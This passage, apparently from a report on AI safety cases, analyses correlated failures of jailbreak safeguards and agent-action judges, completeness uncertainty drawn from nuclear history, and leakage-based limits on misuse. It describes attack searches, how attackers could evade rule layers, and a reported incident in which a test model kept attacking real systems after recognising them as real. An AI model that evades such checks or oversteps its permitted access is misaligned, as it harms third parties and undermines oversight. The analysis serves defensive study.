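| Middle-layer probe | reads the model's activity in a middle layer | 73% | 21% |
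| Likelihood filter | blocks improbable text | 72% | 24% |
| Perturbation aggregator | has the model answer altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | a separate language model that classifies prompts and answers | 3% | 19% |

To get a baseline for interpreting the correlations, Alotaibi and colleagues ran the genetic search three times against the unprotected model. The runs mostly succeeded on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.620. The 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model had correlations between 0.488 and 0.646, and none clearly exceeded the baseline. Five pairs were above it, but by at most 0.026, while the estimates from the unprotected model differed from one another by up to 0.094.

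One of the researchers also regraded 618 answers, most of which were difficult for the grading model. The regrading raised the failure rates by up to 6 percentage points, but still no pair clearly exceeded the comparison level.

The safeguards' failures have correlations near 0.6, so they are not independent, which would require a correlation near 0. The result means only that pairing two particular safeguards added no detectable correlation beyond what the tasks and the attack produced. If two safeguards each fail on 74 per cent of tasks and ρ is 0.62, both fail on about 67 per cent, compared with 55 per cent under independence. A safety case has to use the 67 per cent figure, whatever causes the correlation.

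Safeguards seem to fail together in large part because some tasks are easier for an attacker than others, an effect Eckhardt and Lee described for computer programs. When Alotaibi and colleagues adjusted for how often the attack succeeded on each task without safeguards, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171. On Llama-2, the same adjustment removed only about a third of the correlation.

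The safeguards also looked alike because most of them had little effect. Alotaibi and colleagues sent 800 prompts from the searches to every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, so their correlation was 1. The unprotected model would also have had a correlation of 1 with either safeguard, so Alotaibi and colleagues recommend always including it in such comparisons. Without it, a developer who saw only the correlation might conclude that the filter and the probe share a hidden weakness.

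A low correlation can be just as misleading. The guard model failed on 3 per cent of attempts and the likelihood filter on 72 per cent, and the correlation between them was only 0.110. When two failure rates are this far apart, the correlation cannot go much above 0.11, so a low value does not mean that the safeguards fail almost independently. With these values, the identity gives a joint failure rate of 3 per cent, the same as for the guard alone, so the filter would have stopped almost nothing that the guard missed.

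The first version of the study, from August 2026, reported correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 and attributed them to the model that all the safeguards surround. But some of its attacks had used the same random numbers, so two inactive safeguards could face an identical search and appear to fail alike. Alotaibi and colleagues corrected this in a revised version, where they no longer claim to have found the cause. To find it, they would have to test the same safeguards with a different model.

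### Attacks on the combined safeguards

A developer who has tested each safeguard separately can estimate q by counting the tasks on which every safeguard failed. This count should give a better estimate than multiplying the failure rates, because it already reflects the correlation between failures. For the six safeguards other than the guard model, multiplying the rates gives 14 per cent and counting gives 47 per cent. When Alotaibi and colleagues attacked the six together, they succeeded 57 per cent of the time.

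The count underestimated the attack's success rate in every comparison that could show a difference. For four pairs of safeguards on Vicuna, it was 7 to 9 percentage points too low, and no pair did better than its stronger safeguard alone. For the six safeguards on Llama-2, the predicted success rate was 1.3 per cent, but the actual rate was 6.3 per cent.

Alotaibi and colleagues attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but chance could also explain much of it. If two attacks on the unprotected model each succeeded on 74 per cent of tasks, with a correlation of 0.62 between their successes, both would succeed on only 67 per cent. Counting joint successes would therefore make it appear that two safeguards had stopped 7 per cent of the tasks, even though the model had none. That is about the size of the gap for the pairs.

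With all seven safeguards installed on Vicuna, the attack succeeded in seven of 300 attempts, or 2.3 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the guard model alone. The difference is too small to show that the other six helped. The combination also refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. On another set of harmless prompts it refused 398 of 400, a rate at which few people would want to use the service.

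On Llama-2, none of the 300 attacks on the seven safeguards succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 1 per cent on the success rate, but they came from three runs of the same 100 tasks. Counting each task once raises the bound to 3 per cent. Correlation also cannot be calculated without failures, so the method is least informative about the safeguards that a developer would most like to use. Alotaibi and colleagues do not solve this problem.

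The results also depended on the attack. The search directed by a language model tried about a thirtieth as many prompts as the genetic search and did worse against every safeguard except the guard model. Against the guard, it succeeded 19 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for the genetic search. A developer who had tested only with the genetic search would therefore have underestimated the guard's failure rate against the other search by a factor of six. The correlations also changed, ranging from 0.033 to 0.326 for the 15 pairs without the guard.

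Whether the separate estimates are too high or too low may even depend on the search for attack prompts. In the first version of the study, the separate results predicted a 19 per cent failure rate for six safeguards, but the attack on all six found no prompt that got through.

### Rules and model judges

The seven safeguards were meant to stop harmful answers. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, instead tested checks on AI agents, which are models that take actions such as running commands or deleting files. These checks review each proposed action before it runs. Yang tested a layer of 174 fixed rules, which look for patterns in the text of the action, and four language models acting as judges. The test set had 1,119 actions, 560 of which the checks should have blocked.

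The rules missed 13.4 per cent of the 560 harmful actions and one of the judges missed 10.5 per cent. If they failed independently, 1.4 per cent of the actions would get past both. Seven did, or 1.3 per cent.

Two judges each missed 10.5 per cent of the actions. If their misses were independent, they would both have missed the same 1.1 per cent. They actually both missed 5.2 per cent, or 29 actions, which is a correlation of about 0.43. That correlation is more than twice the highest beta factor, 20 per cent, that Hauge and colleagues suggested for offshore equipment.

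Yang converts such results into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent layers, each with the average miss rate of the real ones, that would miss the same share of actions as the real layers do together:

n = log P(all miss) / log g,

where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two judges, n is log 0.052 / log 0.105, or about 1.3. Two independent layers would score 2, and two equally good layers that always failed together would score 1, so the second judge was worth about a third of an independent layer. The rules and the judge together scored 2.06.

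In these figures, an action counts as caught if a check referred it to a human reviewer. When Yang counted referrals as misses, pairs of judges scored between 1.22 and 1.44, and the rules with one judge scored between 1.86 and 2.09. All four judges together were equivalent to 1.65 layers.

Counting referrals as catches lowered one judge's miss rate from 9.8 per cent of harmful actions to 1.4 per cent. The lower figure is right only if somebody reviews the referrals and stops the harmful actions. A safety case that used it would need evidence about the reviewers as well as the judge.

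A developer should not apply the number of equivalent layers calculated for one set of checks to better checks. If each judge missed only one action in 1,000 and the correlation stayed at 0.43, the pair would equal about 1.1 layers instead of 1.3.

Yang also found that a safeguard can improve without making the whole system safer. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent, with referrals counted as misses. But the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges would have missed. A developer who reported only the rule layer's miss rate would have claimed a benefit that the combined system did not have.

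### Limits of the rule layer

Seven joint misses are too few to establish that the rules and the judge fail independently. The 95 per cent interval for their joint miss rate runs from about 0.5 to 2.6 per cent. If the true rate were at the upper end, the correlation between their misses would be about 0.11. None of the four pairings of the rules with a judge passed Yang's main test for near-independence.

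The rules also miss more harmful actions in areas they were not written to cover. Yang built the rule layer, and the project team had used two of the three sets of test actions to tune or extend it. The rules missed about 6 per cent of harmful actions in those two sets. They missed 46 of 87 (52.9 per cent) in the third set, which covered areas that the standard rules do not target, such as cloud identity and software supply chains.

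The rules missed 431 of 558 examples of harmful code from another research team. The judges missed most of them too, though the rules' failures and a judge's failures were only about halfway between total dependence and independence. Much of the correlation seemed to come from examples that were hard for every check.

Nobody in Yang's study adapted to the checks. An attacker who learned the rules could write an action that matches none of them, so for that attacker the rule layer's miss rate would be 100 per cent. Even if the judge worked as well as before, the joint miss rate would rise from 1.3 to 10.5 per cent.

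### Correlated errors across models

In Yang's comparison, a pair of judges from different companies was no more independent than pairs from one company. The pair, one judge from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was tested on 431 of the harmful actions. With referrals counted as misses, the two judges' correlation was 0.50 and the pair was worth 1.26 layers.

Studies of other tasks also find that different models make the same mistakes. Ghanem cites Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Ghanem also cites Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, as Knight and Leveson had found for human programmers. Combining five programs by majority vote still helped,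 but less than half as much as it would have with independent failures.

Ghanem expects checks without a learned model, such as fixed analysis programs and mathematical proofs, to fail differently from models on the faults those checks cover. Yang's results for the rule layer fit this expectation on familiar cases.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue that alignment techniques, which are meant to stop AI systems from causing harm through their own behaviour, might also fail together. They compare seven techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a sudden jump in ability or a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Three of the techniques fit easily into current training: training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. Five of the conditions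 could defeat all three. The analysis is theoretical and doesn't estimate how often the conditions would arise, so a developer can't use it to calculate ρ.

### The allowance a safety case could defend

For safeguards that all rely on language models, the most defensible assumption at present is that whenever the best safeguard fails, the others fail too. The developer would then claim only the best safeguard's failure rate and treat the others as extra precautions.

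Assuming full dependence weakens the developer's claim less than it seems to. Suppose two safeguards each miss one harmful request in 100. Under full dependence they miss the same requests, so the joint miss rate is 1 per cent. With the correlation of 0.43 from Yang's two judges, it would be 0.44 per cent, and with 0.60, the highest correlation between any two of the main judges, it would be 0.6 per cent. Using one of these correlations would therefore lower the claimed rate by a factor of about two at most, and the developer would have to justify relying on a correlation measured on other safeguards with much higher miss rates. Assuming independence would lower the rate a hundredfold, but the evidence from these judges is against it.

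Assuming full dependence does not give a guaranteed limit either, because it ignores any effect one safeguard has on how another works. On Llama-2, the attack succeeded 6.3 per cent of the time against six safeguards together and 5.3 per cent of the time against the best of them alone. The difference could easily be chance, but the safeguards could also be interfering with each other, since some of them alter the prompt or answer that another one checks.

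The developer should therefore attack all the safeguards together and base q on the result. For the seven safeguards on Vicuna, seven successes in 300 attempts would give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 4.3 per cent on the success rate, if the attempts were independent. This bound does not cover the search directed by a language model, which Alotaibi and colleagues did not report trying on the combination.

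A developer could claim more for a rule layer combined with a model judge, but only for users who do not adapt and for the kinds of action the rules cover. In those cases it is reasonable to assume a correlation of 0.1 between the two layers' misses, since the data do not rule it out. With Yang's miss rates, both layers would then miss about 2.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1.4 per cent if the misses were independent. For attackers who can learn the rules, the safety case should give the rule layer no credit.

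Neither study tested account bans or identity checks. Both safeguards depend less on the wording of a request, so they may fail for different reasons than a classifier does. A developer would need evidence before claiming that they do, including evidence about misusers who take over other people's accounts.

An allowance for safeguards failing together holds only for the combination of safeguards, users and model it was derived from. The guard model's failure rate rose from 3 to 19 per cent when the attacker changed. The middle-layer probe blocked 30 of 800 attack prompts on Vicuna and 514 of 800 on Llama-2, although most of the prompts it blocked on Llama-2 would have failed without it.

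Updating even one safeguard can change how many harmful actions it misses. In Yang's tests, one version of a judge missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions, while an earlier version, tested under slightly different conditions, missed 21. For another judge, a version Yang had not requested answered 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of these the change was visible only in a log of the model used. A developer that retrains its safeguards every day would have to recheck its allowance just as often.

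## Pathways the analysis did not contain

A red team that attacks all of a service's safeguards at once can bound q, the chance that the barriers fail on a demand, but only for the routes it tries. The sum for residual harm has a separate term, u, for harm through routes the safety case omits. An event tree adds up only the sequences the analysts listed, so a sequence nobody thought of adds nothing to the total, however often it occurs.

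Engineers call this doubt "completeness uncertainty". The NRC distinguishes it from parameter uncertainty, which concerns numbers such as a valve's failure rate, and from model uncertainty, which concerns the choice of model. Something may be missing from an analysis because nobody recognised it, or because analysts knew about it but had no agreed way to calculate its effect. In the second case, they can at least list it as an exclusion and put a rough limit on its effect.

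Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Choosing cautious values for the model's parameters would not have corrected the error, because none of them represented lithium-7's contribution.

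### The Reactor Safety Study

In the 1960s, a contractor for the US Atomic Energy Commission put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident between one in 100 million and one in ten quadrillion a year. According to an NRC history, the lower probability implies that a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The commission did not believe the result and blamed the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures.

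In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, to lead a much larger study. His team set out to identify every accident sequence that mattered and estimate its probability and consequences. The *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), published in 1975, analysed two reactors in detail and extended the results to about 100.

The NRC then asked seven experts, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure it understated the uncertainty, and thought the factor of five it allowed for error in its final probability was too small. They were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started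 by people added as little to the risk as the study claimed.

The group wrote that no event tree can be complete in a mathematical sense, and that analysts should instead show that whatever they left out contributes little to the total risk. It counted a missing sequence as significant if it would at least double the total risk.

Its members disagreed about whether the study met this standard. Since 1975, nobody had found a sequence that doubled or tripled the estimated risk, and there was little sign of one in several hundred reactor-years of operation. Some members concluded that unlisted sequences might multiply the risk by a small factor at most, not by ten. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. Frank von Hippel doubted that anyone could have so much confidence in an analysis of a system as complex as a nuclear plant.

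The consulting firm Science Applications, Inc. defended the study's numbers in a reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*. It concluded that the study's estimate of average risk was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. But it agreed with the study's critics that the error bars were too small, and put the factor at 13.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) accepted the Lewis group's findings in January 1979 and withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. On 28 March, the Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The normal cooling pumps had failed, and a maintenance error kept the backup pumps from working. A relief valve opened as designed but stuck open, while the control panel indicated it was closed. Coolant escaped through the valve, and the operators, misled by their instruments, turned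 off pumps they needed.

The study covered part of this accident. It identified small coolant leaks as a likely cause of core damage and ranked them as more important than engineers had thought. It also correctly predicted that the plant would contain most of the radioactive material from such an accident. But it included no sequence in which operators switched off the pumps because they misread an instrument. Neither of the two reactors it analysed had Three Mile Island's design, so nobody can compare the sequences directly.

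Whether the study missed the accident therefore depends on how specifically the accident is described. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, said about 40 years later that the study had missed no important sequence and that its frequencies were more or less right. That is a fair judgement for broad types of accident, but analysts also need to know how each barrier can fail to calculate a frequency. If operators can disable the cooling in a way the analysts left out, the estimated probability of failure on demand (pfd) for the cooling system is too low, and so is the estimated total, even though "small leak" is on the list. A missing route can therefore make q too low as well as add to u.

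### A reserve in the target

An engineer can leave room in a numerical target for harm that nobody has listed. The aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour partly does this by dividing an objective of one accident in ten million hours among an assumed 100 dangerous failure conditions. Regulators assumed a count because otherwise nobody could judge one system until engineers had analysed all the others. The objective was also stricter than past experience, which the International Federation of Airworthiness puts at about four accidents due to aircraft systems in ten million hours.

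Suppose engineers list only 60 such conditions for an aircraft, and each just meets the limit. Together they would cause six catastrophic failures in 100 million hours. The objective allows ten, which leaves a reserve of four for conditions the engineers missed.

The reserve is large enough only if the analysis missed no more than 40 conditions and each one also meets the limit. But nobody has designed the aircraft to keep an unlisted condition within the limit. One unlisted condition with a probability of one in ten million per hour would use up the whole objective, even if the 60 listed conditions never occurred. A reserve is therefore the amount of unlisted harm that a target allows for, and setting one gives no reason to think the actual harm is that small.

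Engineers could support the size of a reserve by checking how far accident rates for similar systems have exceeded early predictions. In aviation, they had decades of accidents to learn from. A language model developer that reserved half its risk threshold for unlisted misuse would have no comparable record to justify the choice.

### Precursors and accident records

A precursor is an event in which part of an accident sequence happens but the accident does not. Operators can put it into an event tree to see how close they came to an accident. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, by the American campaign group Union of Concerned Scientists, gives the example of an emergency coolant pump that turns out to have been broken for some time.

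In the small event tree described earlier, Systems A and B both failed 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.03, or 0.00006, times a year. If the operators learn that A was broken for a whole year, the 0.02 becomes 1, and the frequency for that year rises to 0.003. Such calculations can also give an accident rate across many plants. If 500 plant-years contain ten precursors, each with a one-in-100 chance of becoming an accident, the expected number of accidents is 0.1, or 0.0002 per plant-year.

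A precursor can have a cause that analysts did not anticipate. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. The operators had to make emergency repairs before they could shut the reactor down safely. Rasmussen's team added an estimate for such fires to its study, which came out later that year. Lewis and colleagues named Browns Ferry as the one possible precursor of a major accident that the study had not identified. They also cited it as evidence that people can rescue a plant in ways that analysts don't know how to quantify, which would make the calculated risk too high.

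This method assumes that accidents develop in steps, that somebody notices the early steps, and that analysts know how likely the remaining barriers are to fail. Someone who finds an unguarded way to misuse a language-model service may leave no early signs, so the harm itself could be the first visible event.

Comparing the predicted accident rate with the observed one covers every route, because an accident counts whether or not anybody listed its cause. But a short record gives only a loose upper bound. Suppose analysts predict 0.0001 accidents per plant-year, and the plants then run for 400 plant-years without one. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.0075 per plant-year, so unlisted routes could still add as much as 74 times the predicted risk. The Lewis group was in a similar position, since the upper limit from experience was up to 100 times the study's figure for core melt.

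If the plants then have one accident by 500 plant-years, the prediction is doubtful but not refuted, because the predicted chance of at least one was 5 per cent. Two accidents would be much stronger evidence against it, since the predicted chance of that was only about 0.1 per cent.

A single plant's record is nearly useless for testing a predicted accident rate. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, consider a prediction of one accident in a million years. Forty years without an accident would fit that prediction, but a plant would also have a 96 per cent chance of running that long without one if the true rate were one in 1,000 years.

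The comparison also assumes that the plants stay much the same. After Three Mile Island, operators and regulators changed their practices, so the earlier record no longer described the plants exactly. A service that gets new safeguards every day changes far faster. Its developer may also undercount accidents because it never learns that a particular harm began with the service.

### The Good-Turing estimate

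An analyst with a list of past incidents can estimate how likely the next one is to be of a new kind. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. It uses only the number of kinds seen exactly once, n₁, and the total number of incidents, n:

P(next incident is of a new kind) ≈ n₁/n.

Suppose a company has recorded 200 incidents, and eight kinds of incident appear in the record only once. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 8/200, or 4 per cent. If you pick one of the 200 at random, there is a 4 per cent chance that it is the only one of its kind, and so of a kind missing from the other 199. If the order of the incidents does not matter, the one you picked could just as well be the latest, so the 201st should have about the same chance of being of a new kind.

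The estimate has random error. If the number of kinds seen once varies like a Poisson count, an approximate 95 per cent upper bound is 7 per cent. If the company has 20 incidents a year, it should expect about 0.8 of them to be of kinds it has never seen, with an upper bound of about 1.4. To calculate u, it would also need to know how much harm these incidents do. They might do more than familiar kinds, because nobody has designed a barrier against them.

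The estimate also depends on how the analyst sorts the incidents. Three Mile Island is a known kind of incident if it counts as a small leak, but a new kind if it counts as operators switching off the cooling. Finer categories generally produce more kinds seen only once, which raises the estimate.

The method is a reasonable check for accidents with stable causes. It assumes that incidents are independent and that each kind keeps the same probability, but adaptive adversaries break both assumptions. If the company blocks every kind of misuse in its record, misusers have to find something else. The chance that the next success is of a new kind is then 100 per cent, but the formula still gives 4 per cent.

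People who misuse the model also copy one another. If somebody finds a new method and 50 people use it, the company has 250 incidents but still has eight kinds that it has seen only once. The estimate falls to 3.2 per cent, although the company has just learned that its list was incomplete.

### The floor from a possibly flawed argument

Whatever number a safety case arrives at, it holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord and colleagues call the harmful event X and the soundness of the argument A. The calculation gives P(X|A), the probability of harm if the argument is sound. The probability that matters is

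P(X) = P(A)P(X|A) + P(¬A)P(X|¬A),

where ¬A means that the argument is flawed. The first term cannot be negative, so P(X) is at least P(¬A)P(X|¬A). Better calculations of P(X|A) cannot push the total below this floor.

Suppose a developer claims that the probability of a disaster is one in a million and is 99 per cent confident in its argument. If the argument is flawed, the probability is one in 100. The total is then

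0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in ten thousand, which is 100 times the claim. Nearly all of this comes from the second term. If the developer improved its calculated figure to one in a billion, the total would still be about one in ten thousand.

Ord and colleagues use a safety analysis of a particle accelerator at Brookhaven, New York, to show how easily an argument can contain a mistake. Physicists had calculated that the chance of the accelerator producing matter that would destroy the Earth was below two in a billion a year. Their argument had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

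The accelerator had run for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the analysis. It had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Correcting this further lowered the calculated risk, to less than one in a trillion a year. A flawed argument can therefore have a true conclusion, and P(X|¬A) may be small.

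Some claimed probabilities are too small for any argument to support, because the chance that the figure is wrong must be far greater than the figure itself. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider.

A second argument can lower the floor. If two independent arguments each have a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. With P(X|¬A) still at one in 100, the floor falls from one in 10,000 to one in a million. But arguments, like barriers, can fail together. If a tenth of the flaws affect both arguments, perhaps because both teams started from the same list of pathways, the floor falls only to about 11 in a million.

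The one in 100 for P(X|¬A) is a guess, and Ord and colleagues agree that people have very little idea what value to give it. The total is also very sensitive to this value. In the example, using one in ten would make the total about one in 1,000, and using one in 10,000 would make it about two in a million.

However, a developer who reports one in a million is also guessing that the risk would be about as low even if the argument were wrong. To keep the total risk within twice the reported figure, the developer would have to show that P(X|¬A) is no more than about one in 10,000. That might be possible, for instance if the harm also required rare skills and materials, but it would need a separate argument.

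*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that rough expert probabilities are unavoidable when somebody has to choose. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials either. Doing nothing is also a choice, so declining to estimate the risk does not avoid having to choose.

The formula also applies to the argument of Ord and colleagues. In their example, allowing for a flaw raises the estimated risk from one in a billion to one in a million. Even someone who thinks the argument is 90 per cent likely to be wrong should still estimate the risk at about one in ten million, which is 100 times the original figure.

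The floor rests on a guess, so it is only an estimate, and a developer could not use it as a bound. It is more useful for showing when a claimed figure is smaller than the argument can support. Long operation without harm can lower the floor, as in the earlier example of an assessor who was 90 per cent sure that a system practically never failed.

### The dispute over quantified risk assessment

Some critics conclude that engineers should not rely on calculated risks at all. Rae and colleagues distinguish three claims that people make for calculating risks. The strongest is that the calculated total is accurate enough to compare with a target. A weaker one is that calculating risks improves safety more than similar work without numbers, and the weakest is that it does some good.

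Rae and colleagues reject the claim that the assessments are accurate. If different teams assess the same plant and get very different results, most of them must be wrong, and even close agreement would not prove them right. Defenders reply that critics confuse good assessments with bad ones. Rae and colleagues answer that this distinction helps only if reviewers can tell the two apart, which they call a black art. They also found very little evidence for or against any of the three claims.

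The Union of Concerned Scientists objects to particular inputs to plant risk assessments, arguing that they assume far fewer mistakes by workers than operating experience shows. If so, the estimate would be off in one direction, and widening the margin around it would not be the right correction.

Lewis took a middle position. Interviewed for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, he agreed that the Reactor Safety Study might be right but that nobody could measure whether it was. His group advised the NRC to avoid absolute probabilities unless it had adequate data and could quantify the uncertainty. The group still wanted the NRC to use event trees more widely to decide which problems to address first.

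The study's history supports this advice. Its ranking of small leaks was correct and available more than three years before Three Mile Island, but in 1978 the Lewis group complained that neither the NRC's research nor its regulation gave small leaks enough attention. The total, by contrast, encouraged false confidence. In 1974 Dixy Lee Ray, chair of the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, gave Congress the study's first estimates and said a major accident was about as likely as a poker player being dealt four of a kind twice.

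Rae and colleagues would not abandon the practice either. They believe it probably helps people design safer systems when it is done well, and point out that many of its flaws also affect assessments without numbers. Leaving out a pathway is one of those flaws. A written argument that lists four routes to harm is just as incomplete as an event tree with the same four, and readers of the written argument may find it harder to see how much depends on the list.

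### New routes into a language-model service

A language-model service can gain a new route to harm with any update, whereas a nuclear plant keeps roughly the same design for decades. If the developer gives the model a tool, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, the model can cause harm through its actions as well as its answers. An output classifier trained on harmful text may not recognise a harmful action. Similarly, if the developer lets users upload audio but the input classifier still reads only text, spoken requests reach the model unchecked.

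Fine-tuning access lets customers train the model further on their own examples. This extra training may weaken the model's refusals even if the customer means no harm. The red team tested only the original model, so its tests bound q only for that model.

A company that resells access to the model under its own name may have thousands of users behind one account, so the developer's identity check covers the company but not its users. If one of them misuses the model, the developer must either ban them all or rely on the company to identify the user responsible.

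The developer chooses each of these changes, so it can require an update to the safety case before any takes effect. This would add many routes to the list before anybody could use them. It would not catch a change the developer doesn't know about, such as a setting that differs from what everyone believes it to be.

Something of this kind happened in 2026 during Anthropic's tests of its Claude models, not through misuse of a public service. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), the company had asked Claude models to break into fictional computer systems to measure their abilities. The instructions said the models had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment, the models did have access, and they broke into the real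 systems of three organisations.

In the most serious incident, a model copied login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package online, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One of the three models continued its attack after recognising that its target was real, while another stopped.

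The models had their normal safety training, but Anthropic had deliberately left out the classifiers and monitoring used in its public service. Anthropic judges that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour, so the incidents are not evidence of how often those safeguards fail. They do show how a safety case can omit a route to harm. A case that covered only harmful requests from users would have missed this route, because no user made such a request. A wider case that included testing would probably have listed isolation from the internet as a barrier. Neither company knew that this barrier had a pfd of 1 in the misconfigured environment.

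The four ways of allowing for missing pathways would have given little protection here. Anthropic found the incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved. That is about one run in 23,500, but this rate is a poor forecast for future tests because the incidents had a common cause, and correcting it changes the chance of another.

The Good-Turing estimate depends on how the incidents are categorised. If the three incidents count as three different kinds, each seen once, the estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 3/3, or 100 per cent. If all three count as "test environment connected to the internet by mistake", no kind has appeared exactly once, and the estimate is zero.

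A precursor from another company did help. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic began its review two days later and had identified all three incidents by the following day. But the earliest dated from April, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the breaches might have stayed unknown for much longer.

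The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's revised guidance recommends monitoring, feedback and corrective action for completeness uncertainty. These can reduce the harm from an unlisted pathway by shortening the time it stays open, but they do not give a number for u. An argument that only one pathway leads to serious harm does not give one either, because the developer could be wrong about that too.

Suppose a developer claims that the chance of a large-scale disaster is below one in 10,000 a year. An outside reviewer thinks that the safety case is 95 per cent likely to be sound, and that the chance of disaster is one in 50 if it is unsound. The reviewer's estimate of the risk is therefore at least 0.05 × 0.02, or one in 1,000, which is ten times the developer's claim. More tests of the listed routes would hardly change this. A separate team that drew up its own list of routes might find omissions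 for the developer to correct, which would lower the 5 per cent.

The developer could also lower the one in 50 with a barrier that works whichever route the harm takes. At Three Mile Island, the containment building limited the release of radiation even though nobody had listed the operators' mistake. The closest equivalent for a language model is to remove the dangerous capability from the public version. If the capability is really gone, a new tool, file type or reseller cannot give users access to it, although fine-tuning might restore it.

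## Permitted answers that add up to harmful help

A user can also get harmful help by making only acceptable requests, which the service rightly answers, and combining the answers elsewhere. The user doesn't have to defeat a safeguard or find a route that the safety case missed. In the sum for residual harm, this is part of h2, the chance of harm even when the barriers worked.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) cites a report on people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and asked language models for cover letters and answers to interview questions. Honest applicants ask for the same things, so a classifier that blocked these requests would nearly always be wrong. This kind of help would remain even if a developer reduced q, the chance that the barriers fail on a demand, to zero. Limiting it requires a way to measure how much each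 permitted answer contributes to the harm.

### Impermissible information

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, start from a harmful question, such as a request for malware, and the set of answers that would give somebody dangerous knowledge. They call this knowledge impermissible. The service may never state such an answer, so they measure how much more confident the user becomes in it. If the user's belief in the answer is p₀ before using the service and p₁ afterwards, the leakage is

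p₁ × log₂(p₁/p₀).

The logarithm alone gives the change in bits, where one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. If one user's probability for the answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and another's from 0.001 to 0.009, both rises are ninefold, or 3.2 bits, but the second user still hardly believes the answer. Multiplying by p₁ gives 2.9 for the first user and 0.03 for the second.

Glukhov and colleagues base their safety guarantee on leakage averaged over all the replies the service might give. They count only changes in the user's belief about impermissible answers, whereas the standard measure, mutual information, would also count the user becoming certain of a harmless answer.

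The information censorship constraint requires the expected leakage over k replies to be at most ε for every set of k questions and every user whose initial beliefs belong to a stated collection.

### Randomised response and its cost

Randomised response is one mechanism that meets the constraint for a single reply. Glukhov and colleagues adapt it from a method for protecting privacy in surveys. The service returns the model's answer with probability t and otherwise a safe reply, such as a blank. If L is the highest expected leakage from any single answer, t is ε/L, or 1 if L is below ε. With L at 2 bits and ε at 0.01, t is 0.005, so the service answers one question in 200.

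The mechanism uses the same t for every question so that a blank reveals nothing. If blanks were more common for dangerous questions, a blank would be a hint.

The service's expected usefulness falls to a fraction t of its original level, here 0.5 per cent. A developer could apply the mechanism only to questions that look dangerous, but that would require a classifier to pick them out, and the questions that cause this problem look harmless.

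Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit on the usefulness of any mechanism that satisfies the constraint. An honest user whose subject is unrelated to the harmful question need not lose much. But if a vaccine researcher needs the same knowledge as an attacker, the service can't withhold it from the attacker without also withholding it from the researcher.

The developer would also have to know L, which is a maximum over every possible question and every user belief in the collection. Tests can give a lower bound on L, but not an upper bound.

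### From one answer to many

The proof for randomised response covers only one reply. A user who gets a blank can ask again, and 200 attempts at the same question give a 63 per cent chance of at least one full answer.

Glukhov and colleagues state a theorem that limits the total leakage from k replies to kε plus a term for dependence between the replies. The dependence term can be much larger than kε. The theorem covers questions chosen in advance, so it does not apply to a user who reads each reply before choosing the next question.

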